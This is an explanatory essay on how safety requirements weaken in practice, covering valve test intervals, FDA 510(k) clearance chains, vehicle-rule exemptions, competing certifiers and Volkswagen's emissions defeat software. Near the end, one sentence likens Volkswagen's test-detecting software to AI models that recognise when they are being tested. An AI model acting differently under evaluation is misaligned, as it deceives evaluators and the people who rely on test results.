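The plant has lost a level with the same hardware, by shutting down less often for tests. The valve drops a level when the interval between tests exceeds 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. If pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, the expected time between ruptures falls from about 2,300 years to about 760, well short of the company's target of 2,000.

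Testing a valve fully usually means closing it, which stops production. A plant under pressure from cheaper rivals therefore has a reason to lengthen the time between tests. The valve, its certificate and the wording of the standard all stay the same, so reading the standard would not reveal this avoidance. Only the maintenance records show that the plant no longer achieves the SIL 2 rating in its design documents.

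The simple formula also underestimates the probability of failure, because it assumes every test finds every fault. Suppose yearly tests find 90% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden for the valve's 15-year life. The faults that tests find contribute 0.9 × 0.0044, or about 0.0039. The hidden faults contribute 0.1 × 0.000001 × 131,400 / 2, or about 0.0066. The total is 0.0105, so the valve falls to SIL 1 even if the plant does every test.

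### Plants built before the standard

IEC 61511, first published in 2003, applies these ideas to refineries, chemical works and other process plants. The International Society of Automation adopted it for the United States in 2004 as ANSI/ISA 84.00.01 and added a clause for existing systems. Owners of safety systems built to earlier codes or practices only had to "determine and document" that the equipment was designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating in a safe manner. Engineers call this the grandfather clause. Its wording closely follows a 1992 federal workplace safety rule on highly hazardous chemicals.

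Under the clause, owners still had to test old plants but did not have to redesign their systems to meet a SIL. There is a sound argument for this, since replacing the controls of a working plant is expensive and can introduce new faults, and an old relay system may be very reliable. But the clause had no end date, so a system from 1985 could still qualify in 2025, and it let the owner decide what counted as safe. An owner who did the work honestly would end up estimating failure rates and test intervals anyway, but one who did not could file a short statement, and outsiders would learn of it only if an inspector asked for the file.

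The American exemption for existing plants became part of the international standard in 2016, when the second edition of IEC 61511 included a nearly identical clause. The exemption therefore survived when the United States replaced its modified text with the international one in 2018.

### Overdue tests

Good data on overdue safety tests are scarce, mainly because the complete records belong to the operators. The closest thing to a regular survey comes from Norway's offshore safety regulator, which collects figures from operators every year on how often safety equipment fails its tests and how much maintenance of safety-critical equipment is overdue. Regulators elsewhere could ask for the same figures with little extra work, since plants need them to calculate their own failure probabilities.

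Between 2004 and 2007, Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected maintenance on nearly 100 offshore installations. It reported that companies often had trouble understanding the state of their own plant because they recorded overdue and defective safety-critical equipment in complicated ways. If managers cannot tell which tests are late, they cannot know the failure probability of their safety systems. The programme covered only selected installations, so its findings don't give an industry-wide rate.

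A test can also leave a device worse than before. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The tank had an independent switch that should have stopped the filling. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position afterwards. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, and without it the switch could not work on the night of the overflow. The depot's records could still have shown a completed test, in which case the formula would have counted the switch as good as new.

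### Targets against prescriptions

The argument for reliability targets is that they allow better designs. A rule requiring relays would have excluded controllers that check themselves many times a second, whereas a fault in a relay may go unnoticed until the next test. A drive can stop a heavy machine sooner by braking it under power than by cutting the power and letting it coast. A rule requiring fences would have excluded robots that hand parts to people. Targets also make trade-offs visible. For example, a plant that wants fewer shutdowns for testing can fit a second valve and calculate whether it makes up for the less frequent tests.

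Targets can still go out of date. The American seat-back limit is a performance requirement, and it has not changed since 1967. A SIL avoids part of this problem because the engineer derives it from the hazard at a particular plant, but its accuracy depends on the engineer's estimates.

The main objection is that the estimates depend on honestly reported failure data. If the valve's true failure rate is three per million hours and not one, yearly tests give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.013, the same as testing a valve with the lower rate every three years. Few plants could discover such an error themselves. To show with 95% confidence that a valve fails no more than once per million hours, a plant needs about three million hours of service without a failure, or roughly 340 valve-years. A plant with 20 such valves would need 17 years. Most firms therefore rely on pooled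 data or on analysis by the manufacturer, which benefits from a low figure and may never hear about valves that maintenance staff repair or scrap on site.

Reliability targets also take more skill to apply than prescriptive rules. In 2003 Tammy Forman, a safety engineer at DaimlerChrysler, told Control Design that conforming to the new NFPA 79 took attention to detail, and in the magazine's view few other users could match the company's programme. An inspector with little training can see whether an emergency stop uses relays, but checking a failure probability takes someone who can question the data behind it. Small firms may be safer with a prescriptive rule they can follow than with a better target they calculate badly.

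NFPA's committee still prescribes the design of the emergency-stop actuator, the part a person has to find in an emergency. The draft for the 2024 edition, NFPA (2022), requires a red actuator on a yellow background, and push-buttons must be the palm or mushroom-head type. The draft of the next edition, NFPA (2025), still bars emergency-stop switches that are flat or exist only on a screen, and it widens the definition of a screen control to include black-and-white displays. The committee has so far refused to allow touch-screen emergency stops, which would save manufacturers a part and some wiring.

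## Exemptions, product categories and approval by similarity

NFPA 79 bans touch-screen emergency stops on industrial machines, but it does not cover hand-carried power tools, so their makers can ignore the ban. Every standard has a limited scope. A manufacturer whose product is covered can sometimes ask a regulator for an exemption. In some industries it can also win approval by showing that its product resembles one already on sale, even if nobody ever tested the older product for safety.

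Exemptions, product categories and approval by similarity leave the text of a safety requirement unchanged, and most of them began for good reasons. They do the most damage when products the requirement doesn't cover come to outsell those it does, or when firms spend decades launching new products under an exception meant for a few old ones.

### Clearing a medical device by comparison

The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices in 1976, after injuries from products such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk. A new device in class III, the riskiest, needs "premarket approval", for which the manufacturer normally submits clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

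Thousands of devices were already on sale, and Congress let them stay. But if every new competitor had needed full approval, the firms that happened to be selling in 1976 would have had the market to themselves. So Congress also admitted new devices that were equivalent to the old ones. The route takes its name, 510(k), from a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it works as follows:

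1. The manufacturer chooses a "predicate", a device already legally on sale.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It shows that the technology is the same, or that any differences raise no different questions of safety and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", it clears the new device for sale.

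A manufacturer doesn't always need test results to show that a new device is similar enough to an existing one. Moriarty's *510K Flow Charts* reproduces the FDA's decision chart, marked up by a law firm suing over a hip implant. Under the chart, reviewers consider performance data only if the device's description does not settle the question.

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so clearances form chains. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) points out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Clearance therefore means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe than its predicate. Even a device that its maker has recalled can be a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court condemned it.

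The FDA still clears devices through chains of equivalence that lead back to 1976. In its letter clearing some hip stems that DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, submitted in December 2023, the agency found them equivalent to devices on sale before that year's law. Innolitics, a consultancy, keeps a public copy of the letter.

### Ten small losses

A chain of approvals can lose safety even when every step looks harmless. Suppose the first hip stem in a chain breaks at three times the load of normal walking, and each successor keeps 95% of the strength of the one before. The tenth successor has 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original strength, so it breaks at 1.8 times the walking load. The twenty-second breaks at 0.97 times that load, so it fails when the patient walks. No reviewer would see a loss of more than 5%, which a laboratory testing a handful of samples could easily miss. Statisticians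 call the same problem in drug trials "biocreep".

The losses accumulate only if successors tend to be weaker than their predicates. If some were stronger and others weaker, safety would not necessarily decline over time, and many real devices are better than their predicates. But a firm chooses its own predicate, and a weak one is easier to match.

The FDA could stop this gradual loss of strength by comparing every device with the original. The second successor, at about 90% of the original strength, would then fail a test requiring 95%. But a fixed benchmark can become outdated as knowledge advances, as the seat-back limit did.

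### The ASR hip

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, the ball and the cup are both made of a cobalt-chromium alloy. Surgeons hoped this design would outlast the usual metal ball in a plastic cup. But the surfaces can shed metal particles that damage the surrounding tissue, and the patient then needs a second operation, called a revision, to replace the implant.

DePuy's ASR hips reached American patients through 510(k). The FDA cleared the first ASR cup in August 2005, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. According to Innolitics, the cup's predicates were two DePuy products and a metal-on-metal hip from Wright Medical. A later version, the ASR 300, used as predicates the first ASR cup and a cup whose file number dates from 1982. In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL in larger sizes, with heads of 57 to 63 millimetres. DePuy provided no clinical data and relied on similarities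 in design and material. Researchers found 95 different devices in the ancestry of the ASR XL.

Metal-on-metal hips belonged to class III, so they seem like the kind of product for which Congress wanted clinical evidence. But because firms had sold such hips before 1976, the law let new versions use 510(k) until the FDA issued an order requiring full approval. The FDA was slow to issue these orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k) in fiscal years 2003 to 2007.

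DePuy began recalling an ASR cup in March 2010 and withdrew the whole ASR range worldwide that August, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed a revision within five years. Under British guidance at the time, the highest acceptable rate was 10% after ten years. Later results were worse, and one English centre estimated that nearly half of its ASR XL hips would fail within six years.

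The larger sizes may have contributed to the ASR's failure. In 2012 researchers used the same registry to study metal-on-metal total hips of all makes. For a man of 60, the five-year revision rate was 3.2% with a 28-millimetre head and 5.1% with a 52-millimetre one. A change that looks minor on a list of similarities therefore went with a higher failure rate. Because these figures cover many brands, they don't show how much of the ASR's failure was due to size and how much to its design.

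The 510(k) process seems only partly responsible for the FDA's failure to notice the high revision rates, though the researchers who traced the ancestry blamed it, as The Gray Sheet's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reported. A two-year trial with a few hundred patients might have missed the problem, because many of the failures came later. Joint registries in Australia and Britain revealed it, but the United States had no national registry. The ASR was also sold in Europe, where private certifiers approve devices, before it reached American patients.

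In 2016 the FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, 40 years after the law that had allowed their sale based on similarity to existing devices. Manufacturers stopped selling them in the United States.

### The argument over 510(k)

The Supreme Court had already described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" in a 1996 case about a pacemaker part. It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval.

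In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reported on 510(k) at the FDA's request. It concluded that the route could not be a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness, because the law did not set it up as one. It advised the FDA to replace the route instead of modifying it further. The institute did not claim that most cleared devices were dangerous. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not think the route should be eliminated.

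Both sides have cited recall figures. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious, and found that 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), while 19% involved devices with full approval. But far more devices use 510(k). The FDA clears roughly 3,000 a year that way and fully approves a few dozen. A 2021 analysis of devices from 2008 to 2017 found recalls for about 11% of those cleared by 510(k) and 27% of those with full approval. The FDA reserves full approval for riskier products, which would probably fail more often under any system, so the lower recall rate for 510(k) devices doesn't show that 510(k) is the better process.

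A comparison within 510(k) is more useful. In 2023 researchers reported that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. Some types of device are more dangerous than others, which could explain part of this. But it is also what one would expect if devices inherit faults from their predicates, and a rule against using recalled predicates would impose little burden.

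The FDA argues that most new devices are modest improvements on old ones, and that a full trial for each would delay the improvements and keep small firms out. This argument is strong for a bandage or a blood-pressure monitor, but much weaker for an implant that stays in the body for 20 years, where a failure means surgery.

The agency has tightened the route since 2011. In 2014 it told manufacturers they could not take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2018 it disclosed that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. The next year it opened an alternative for some familiar types of device, in which the manufacturer shows that its product meets minimum performance criteria set by the FDA instead of testing it against a predicate. In 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance advising firms to choose predicates without unresolved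 safety problems or design-related recalls. But guidance is not binding and the legal test remains substantial equivalence, so a firm may still be able to gain clearance with a poor predicate.

### Light trucks and the passenger-car rules

The bumper standard, whose test speeds NHTSA halved in 1982, has never covered multipurpose passenger vehicles. Federal rules define these as vehicles for ten people or fewer that have a truck chassis or special features for occasional off-road use. The category includes SUVs and most minivans. The standard also excludes pickup trucks.

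The exclusion is far more generous than an exemption. Under the eCFR's *Bumper Standard*, a carmaker can apply to exempt a model built for a special use if a compliant bumper would unreasonably interfere with that use. It must label the exempted vehicles, and the exemption ends when production stops or when NHTSA decides that the model has changed so much that it no longer serves the special use. An SUV maker doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, and the exclusion applies whether or not its customers drive off road, which most don't.

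This mattered little in the 1970s. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, sedans and station wagons made up about 80% of new light vehicles in 1975 and SUVs about 2%. By 2023 sedans and wagons had fallen to about a quarter, and SUVs made up more than half. The bumper rule therefore applies to a much smaller share of new vehicles, although nobody has narrowed its scope.

The missing rule also affects car owners. In the bumper test, a pendulum strikes the car between 16 and 20 inches above the ground, so cars have bumpers in that zone. An SUV's bumper can sit higher and ride over the car's bumper, crushing the lamps and bonnet behind it. In 2003 carmakers voluntarily agreed to line up the front structures of light trucks with the same zone by September 2009. The agreement was about serious crashes and doesn't limit the damage from a bump in a car park.

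Carmakers made SUVs because buyers liked them and because fuel-economy rules were looser for light trucks, not to escape the bumper rule. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car, with a removable rear seat so that it would count as a light truck for fuel economy.

NHTSA eventually extended the more important crash rules to light trucks, but usually many years later:

| Requirement | Cars, from | Light trucks, from | Gap |
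|---|---|---|---|
| Head restraints | 1969 | 1991 | 22 years |
| Side-door strength | 1973 | 1993 | 20 years |
| Roof strength | 1973 | 1994 | 21 years |
| Third brake light | 1985 | 1993 | 8 years |

For about two decades, a family that replaced its car with an SUV could lose several legally required protections without knowing it, though some manufacturers fitted the equipment anyway. The delays seem to have had causes besides lobbying. The rules were written when light trucks were mostly work vehicles, and NHTSA had to justify extending each one to light trucks in a separate rulemaking. Only the bumper standard was never extended, probably because it mainly prevents repair bills rather than deaths.

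### Robotaxis and rules written for drivers

Engineers and regulators wrote the federal car standards when every car had a human driver. FMVSS 135 requires a brake pedal, and FMVSS 111 requires that the driver have a view to the rear. A self-driving vehicle without manual controls cannot meet these requirements.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, makes a vehicle of this kind, with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Zoox certified that its robotaxi met all the federal standards. NHTSA began investigating that certification in 2022. According to InsideEVs, NHTSA closed the investigation in 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. The exemption programme had been open only to imported vehicles, and NHTSA had exempted 347 of them from 2016 through 2024. According to Covington, the programme does not let a company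 charge for rides.

To do that, Zoox needed a different exemption. In August 2025 it asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, covering wipers, defrosting, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glass and two aspects of occupant protection. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), NHTSA had to find that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one, and that an exemption was in the public interest. Like substantial equivalence, this legal test is a comparison, but Zoox could not choose what to compare its vehicle with. The test still leaves a lot to judgement, because "overall" allows a strength in one area to make up for a missing feature in another.

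NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives it as 2,500 over the whole two years, which appears to be a mistake. The exemption has conditions that a 510(k) clearance usually lacks. Zoox cannot sell the vehicles to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA can withdraw the exemption, and it controls how Zoox operates through "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology improves.

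NHTSA is also rewriting the standards themselves, so that later vehicles would need no exemption. In 2026 it proposed four changes for vehicles without manual controls:

- FMVSS 102: no gear-position display.
- FMVSS 103 and 104: no requirements for windscreen defrosting or wiping.
- FMVSS 110: the tyre-information label, now on the "driver's side", goes on the left side or another approved place.
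- FMVSS 135: no brake pedal or hand brake control.

In October NHTSA added a proposal on vehicle lighting, including cyan lights for automated vehicles. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that the changes particularly suit Tesla. They would also suit Zoox, since its vehicles also lack a steering wheel.

### Corrections or loopholes?

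Most of the proposed changes are sensible. A gear display is useless in a vehicle that no person drives, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* points out. The brake proposal is the best of them because it replaces a prescriptive requirement with the performance requirement it was meant to serve, as the better revisions of NFPA 79 did. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says every vehicle will still have to meet the same stopping distances. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, supported Zoox's petition. According to Covington, so did Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for disabled people, some of whom cannot drive an ordinary car.

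The wiper proposal is less convincing. A person no longer needs to see through the glass, but cameras and other sensors still have to work in rain and dirt. The old clause protected the driver's view, and the proposal removes it for vehicles that drive themselves without requiring clean sensors.

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, opposed the exemption. Its *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026) accuses NHTSA of "governing by exemption" and quotes the agency's own guidance that an exemption is not a way to excuse a manufacturer because compliance would be inconvenient. The federation argues that granting Zoox's request would set a de facto standard for the whole industry, much as a cleared device becomes a predicate. It is also concerned about hackers and about passengers being trapped after a crash. Like Zoox, the unions have an interest in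 the outcome, because their members include transit workers who may lose work to robotaxis. NHTSA went on to require some measures similar to those the federation requested, such as incident reports. Outsiders can't fully check the safety comparison, because Zoox asked for confidentiality and the public file contains redacted versions.

The more serious gap is that neither state licensing, which tests human drivers, nor federal standards, which test cars, checks whether a robotaxi drives competently. In July 2026, two weeks before the exemption took effect, Zoox recalled its software because smoke could confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). A steering wheel, wipers and a brake pedal would not have prevented this fault. This is a good argument that the old clauses were never going to protect anyone from bad automated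 driving, but it is also an argument against removing them without replacing them.

NHTSA knows about the gap. It says its brake proposal ensures that a vehicle can stop when commanded, and that it is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Until those exist, it relies on investigating defects and ordering recalls, which it can do only after a fault has appeared. A group that NHTSA funds has $5 million and three years to gather data for the new performance standards. That would take it to mid-2029, and a rule would have to follow. The UN body for vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026 with American support, but NHTSA would need its own rulemaking to adopt it.

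If NHTSA finishes removing the old clauses before the driving standards are ready, manufacturers will no longer need exemptions, and the cap on numbers and the special reporting conditions will disappear. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times the current limit, so it has a strong commercial reason to want the standards changed quickly. NHTSA could keep these protections by continuing the exemptions until the driving standards take effect and removing the remaining clauses on the same day.

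## What happens when testers compete for customers

Zoox, like other American carmakers, could certify its own vehicle. Many other industries leave certification to an outside tester to reduce the incentive to bend the result, but the tested firm usually chooses and pays that tester. AI companies likewise choose the outside evaluators of their models. A firm that dislikes a result can hire a different tester next time.

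Buyers who rely on a certificate have reason to avoid a tester that passes everything, but that protection disappears when the harm falls on other people. If a car passes a smog check with a broken catalytic converter, the driver avoids paying for a repair and the inspection station keeps a customer. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station the driver uses.

### Why a second station changes the first

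*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) models the choice facing vehicle inspection stations in Chile. Firms bid for the right to run stations there, and the winning bid caps the price of an inspection. In practice stations always charge the cap, so they can attract drivers with lenient inspections but not with lower prices.

An example with invented figures shows how the model works. A town has 100 drivers and two stations, and each station keeps $20 per inspection. If both are honest or both are lenient, they split the drivers equally. If only one is lenient, it attracts 75 drivers, and the other 25, whose cars are in good order, prefer the shorter queue at the honest station. A lenient station also risks losing its concession, which costs it an average of $7 for every car it inspects. A station's earnings then depend on what its rival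 does:

| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $1,000 | $500 |
| Station is lenient | $975 | $650 |

Both stations earn the most if both stay honest. But a station that thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or lenient can expect $750 from honesty and about $812 from leniency, so leniency is the better choice. If both reason this way, both are lenient and each earns $650. A single station serving the whole town would have all 100 drivers anyway, so leniency would cost it $7 a car and bring in no extra customers.

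A penalty above $10 a car could solve the problem, because testing honestly would then be more profitable whatever the rival did. But Chile's inspectors already make unannounced visits to each station about once a week, and they still have trouble detecting cheating. They cannot directly observe a manipulated test, and when every station in a town passes a similar share of cars, none of them stands out.

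### Smog checks in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, and most stations also repaired cars or sold petrol. Servicing one popular SUV could bring in more than $2,200 a year, so the test was worth far less to a station than the driver's other business. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations with more competitors were more likely to lose these customers.

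On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for the cars' age, mileage and model. That is about one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Crowded areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the researchers looked for signs that cheating explained the pattern. Their best evidence comes from the test itself, which reads faults from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the faults beforehand, but the computer then needs about 50 miles of driving to finish its self-checks. New York let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so erasing faults worked better on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition also did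 not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, since those stations had no customers to lose.

In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, newly opened stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded more to competition than the rest.

Most New York drivers could already choose among many stations, so the study mainly measures the effect of adding one more rival to a crowded market. That effect was less than a tenth of a percentage point. This doesn't mean competition hardly matters, because the study cannot show how stations would behave if drivers had no choice.

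### Chile: from one station to two

Chile allows that comparison because many of its towns had only one inspection firm. Between 2015 and 2024 the government brought additional firms into 13 of the 63 local markets that Barahona and colleagues studied, mostly because the number of cars had grown. The researchers tracked cars by licence plate across more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, and compared how the same car fared at the same station before and after a rival arrived.

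The share of cars passing the smog check rose by about 5 percentage points from 90%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Pass rates for the safety check rose by a similar amount, and the overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 points. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, which suggests the existing firm wanted to be known for easy passes before its customers had an alternative.

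Most of the change came with the first rival, and further rivals added little. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they found almost no effect there either. This reconciles the two studies, since much of the cheating has already happened in a crowded market. Firms may also start cheating in other markets. *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), a master's thesis on the same Chilean inspections, found that firms learned to distort their pass rates in one market and then did the same in unrelated ones.

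Air quality seems to have worsened in markets that gained a competitor, where levels of fine particles rose by about 20%. But this estimate is based on only seven markets, its margin of error is wide, and the effect faded after two years. Traffic, industry and wood stoves all produce fine particles, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

The study found no increase in road accidents, although more cars were passing the safety check. Drivers who chose a lenient station bore part of the risk themselves, so they may have repaired bad brakes later or driven more carefully, which would have limited the harm from lenient testing. Accidents have many causes, though, and the study could easily have missed a small increase.

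Barahona and colleagues conclude that the government should give each market to a single firm. They calculate that vehicle emissions are 31.3% higher in Santiago, and 18.6% higher in the rest of the country, than they would be under that system. No market in the study went from several firms to one, so the calculation assumes that removing a rival would undo the effect of adding one. A firm that had already learned to cheat might be slow to stop, even though it would no longer gain from cheating.

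### Assigning the auditor in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix the incentive comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already looked strict, because an auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

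Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system produced largely worthless reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported a reading below the legal limit when an independent check found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

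The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
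- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for factories assigned to them than for factories that had hired them. The problem therefore lay mostly in the arrangement, not in a few dishonest auditors.

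The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between factories. The biggest polluters made the largest cuts. They had reason to, because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst readings. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest audits would probably not have reduced pollution.

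The trial made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The changes probably depended on each other. An auditor paid a generous flat fee could take the money and skip the measurements if nobody repeated any of them. Repeat checks alone would be weak if factories still hired the auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business.

### PIP and its certifier

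EU law requires a private tester, called a notified body, to certify a higher-risk medical device before its manufacturer can sell it in the EU. The certificate is valid in every member state. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from any EU country and pays its fees.

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

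The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. PIP is therefore weak evidence about competition between certifiers, since a single European certifier following the same rules could also have missed the fraud. An undercover investigation in 2012 is better evidence of what competition did. Journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal-on-metal hip implant with a design much like DePuy's failed ASR. Although its documents showed its dangers, the journalists found a notified body prepared to approve it.

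### A stricter law that keeps moving

The EU responded to PIP with the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples, and it limits certificates to five years. Every notified body had to reapply for authorisation, and experts from other countries took part in the assessment.

Europe had had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. Only about 20 held the new authorisation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and they had more to check on each device. They could not recertify everything on the market in time, so the EU moved the dates:

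- April 2020: During the pandemic, the EU delays the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021.
- January 2022: It gives makers of many diagnostic tests, which come under a companion regulation, up to several more years.
- March 2023: It extends the life of many old certificates from May 2024 to December 2027 for the riskiest devices and December 2028 for others. The manufacturer must have applied for a new certificate by May 2024.
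- June 2024: It extends the dates for diagnostic tests again, to as late as December 2029.

A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, a law firm's briefing, attributes the extensions to a shortage of capacity at the notified bodies. The extensions are easier to defend than the postponements of the American airbag rule, because a hospital that cannot buy a certified device may have nothing to replace it with. But a high-risk implant can stay on sale until the end of 2027, 17 years after inspectors exposed PIP, under a certificate that predates the stricter checks. Its maker already has to follow the new rules on monitoring devices after sale, so patients have some of the new protections.

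The shortage also strengthened the testers' bargaining position, because a notified body with a long waiting list loses little if a client leaves. That should make it less afraid to refuse a certificate, but nobody seems to have measured whether refusals became more common. Any gain in strictness came with long delays for manufacturers, and patients may have suffered too, where firms stopped selling a product instead of recertifying it.

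In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the negotiations, acknowledges that the extensions left the underlying problems unsolved. The proposal would generally remove the five-year limit on certificates and keep periodic reviews based on risk. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, strongly supports this change. It would spare testers much repeated paperwork, but it would also remove the only deadline for renewing the whole certificate.

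In a less visible change, notified bodies would no longer review manufacturers' periodic safety reports for "well-established technology" devices, even high-risk implants. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the criteria for this category, such as "simple" and "stable", leave room for interpretation, though the law firm wanted the relaxation to go further. If regulators interpret the category broadly, a maker could argue that an implant qualifies because similar ones have been on sale for years, and the ASR hip showed that this reasoning is dangerous.

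The proposal also strengthens the supervision of notified bodies through joint teams of national and European experts, but manufacturers would still choose and pay their certifiers. Most member states support the reform overall, though several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some also fear that lower fees for small manufacturers would leave notified bodies short of money, which could make the remaining clients more valuable to them.

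The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text for the MDR and IVDR revisions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. Parliament would then have to agree on a final version with the member states.

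### Volkswagen's way round the test

A firm can get past even a strict tester if its product can recognise the test. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, on rollers, at speeds set out in a published schedule. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel engines that detected signs of this procedure, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, and then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. AI models that recognise a test pose a similar problem.

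Volkswagen wanted to sell American drivers diesel cars that were clean, economical and cheap, but its engineers could not meet the emissions limit within their budget and design. Running the emissions controls fully all the time would have worn out filters, used more fuel or required a larger tank of the fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides.

American law already banned such "defeat devices", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approved the cars, was not competing for Volkswagen's business. Assigning testers at random would have made no difference, because an honest laboratory running the standard test would have got a clean result. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable testing equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where two of the three far exceeded the limit. After more than a year of questions from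 regulators, Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

From 2017 the EU also required new models to pass a road test, which was much harder for cars to detect than the laboratory test. At first the EU let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give carmakers time to adapt.

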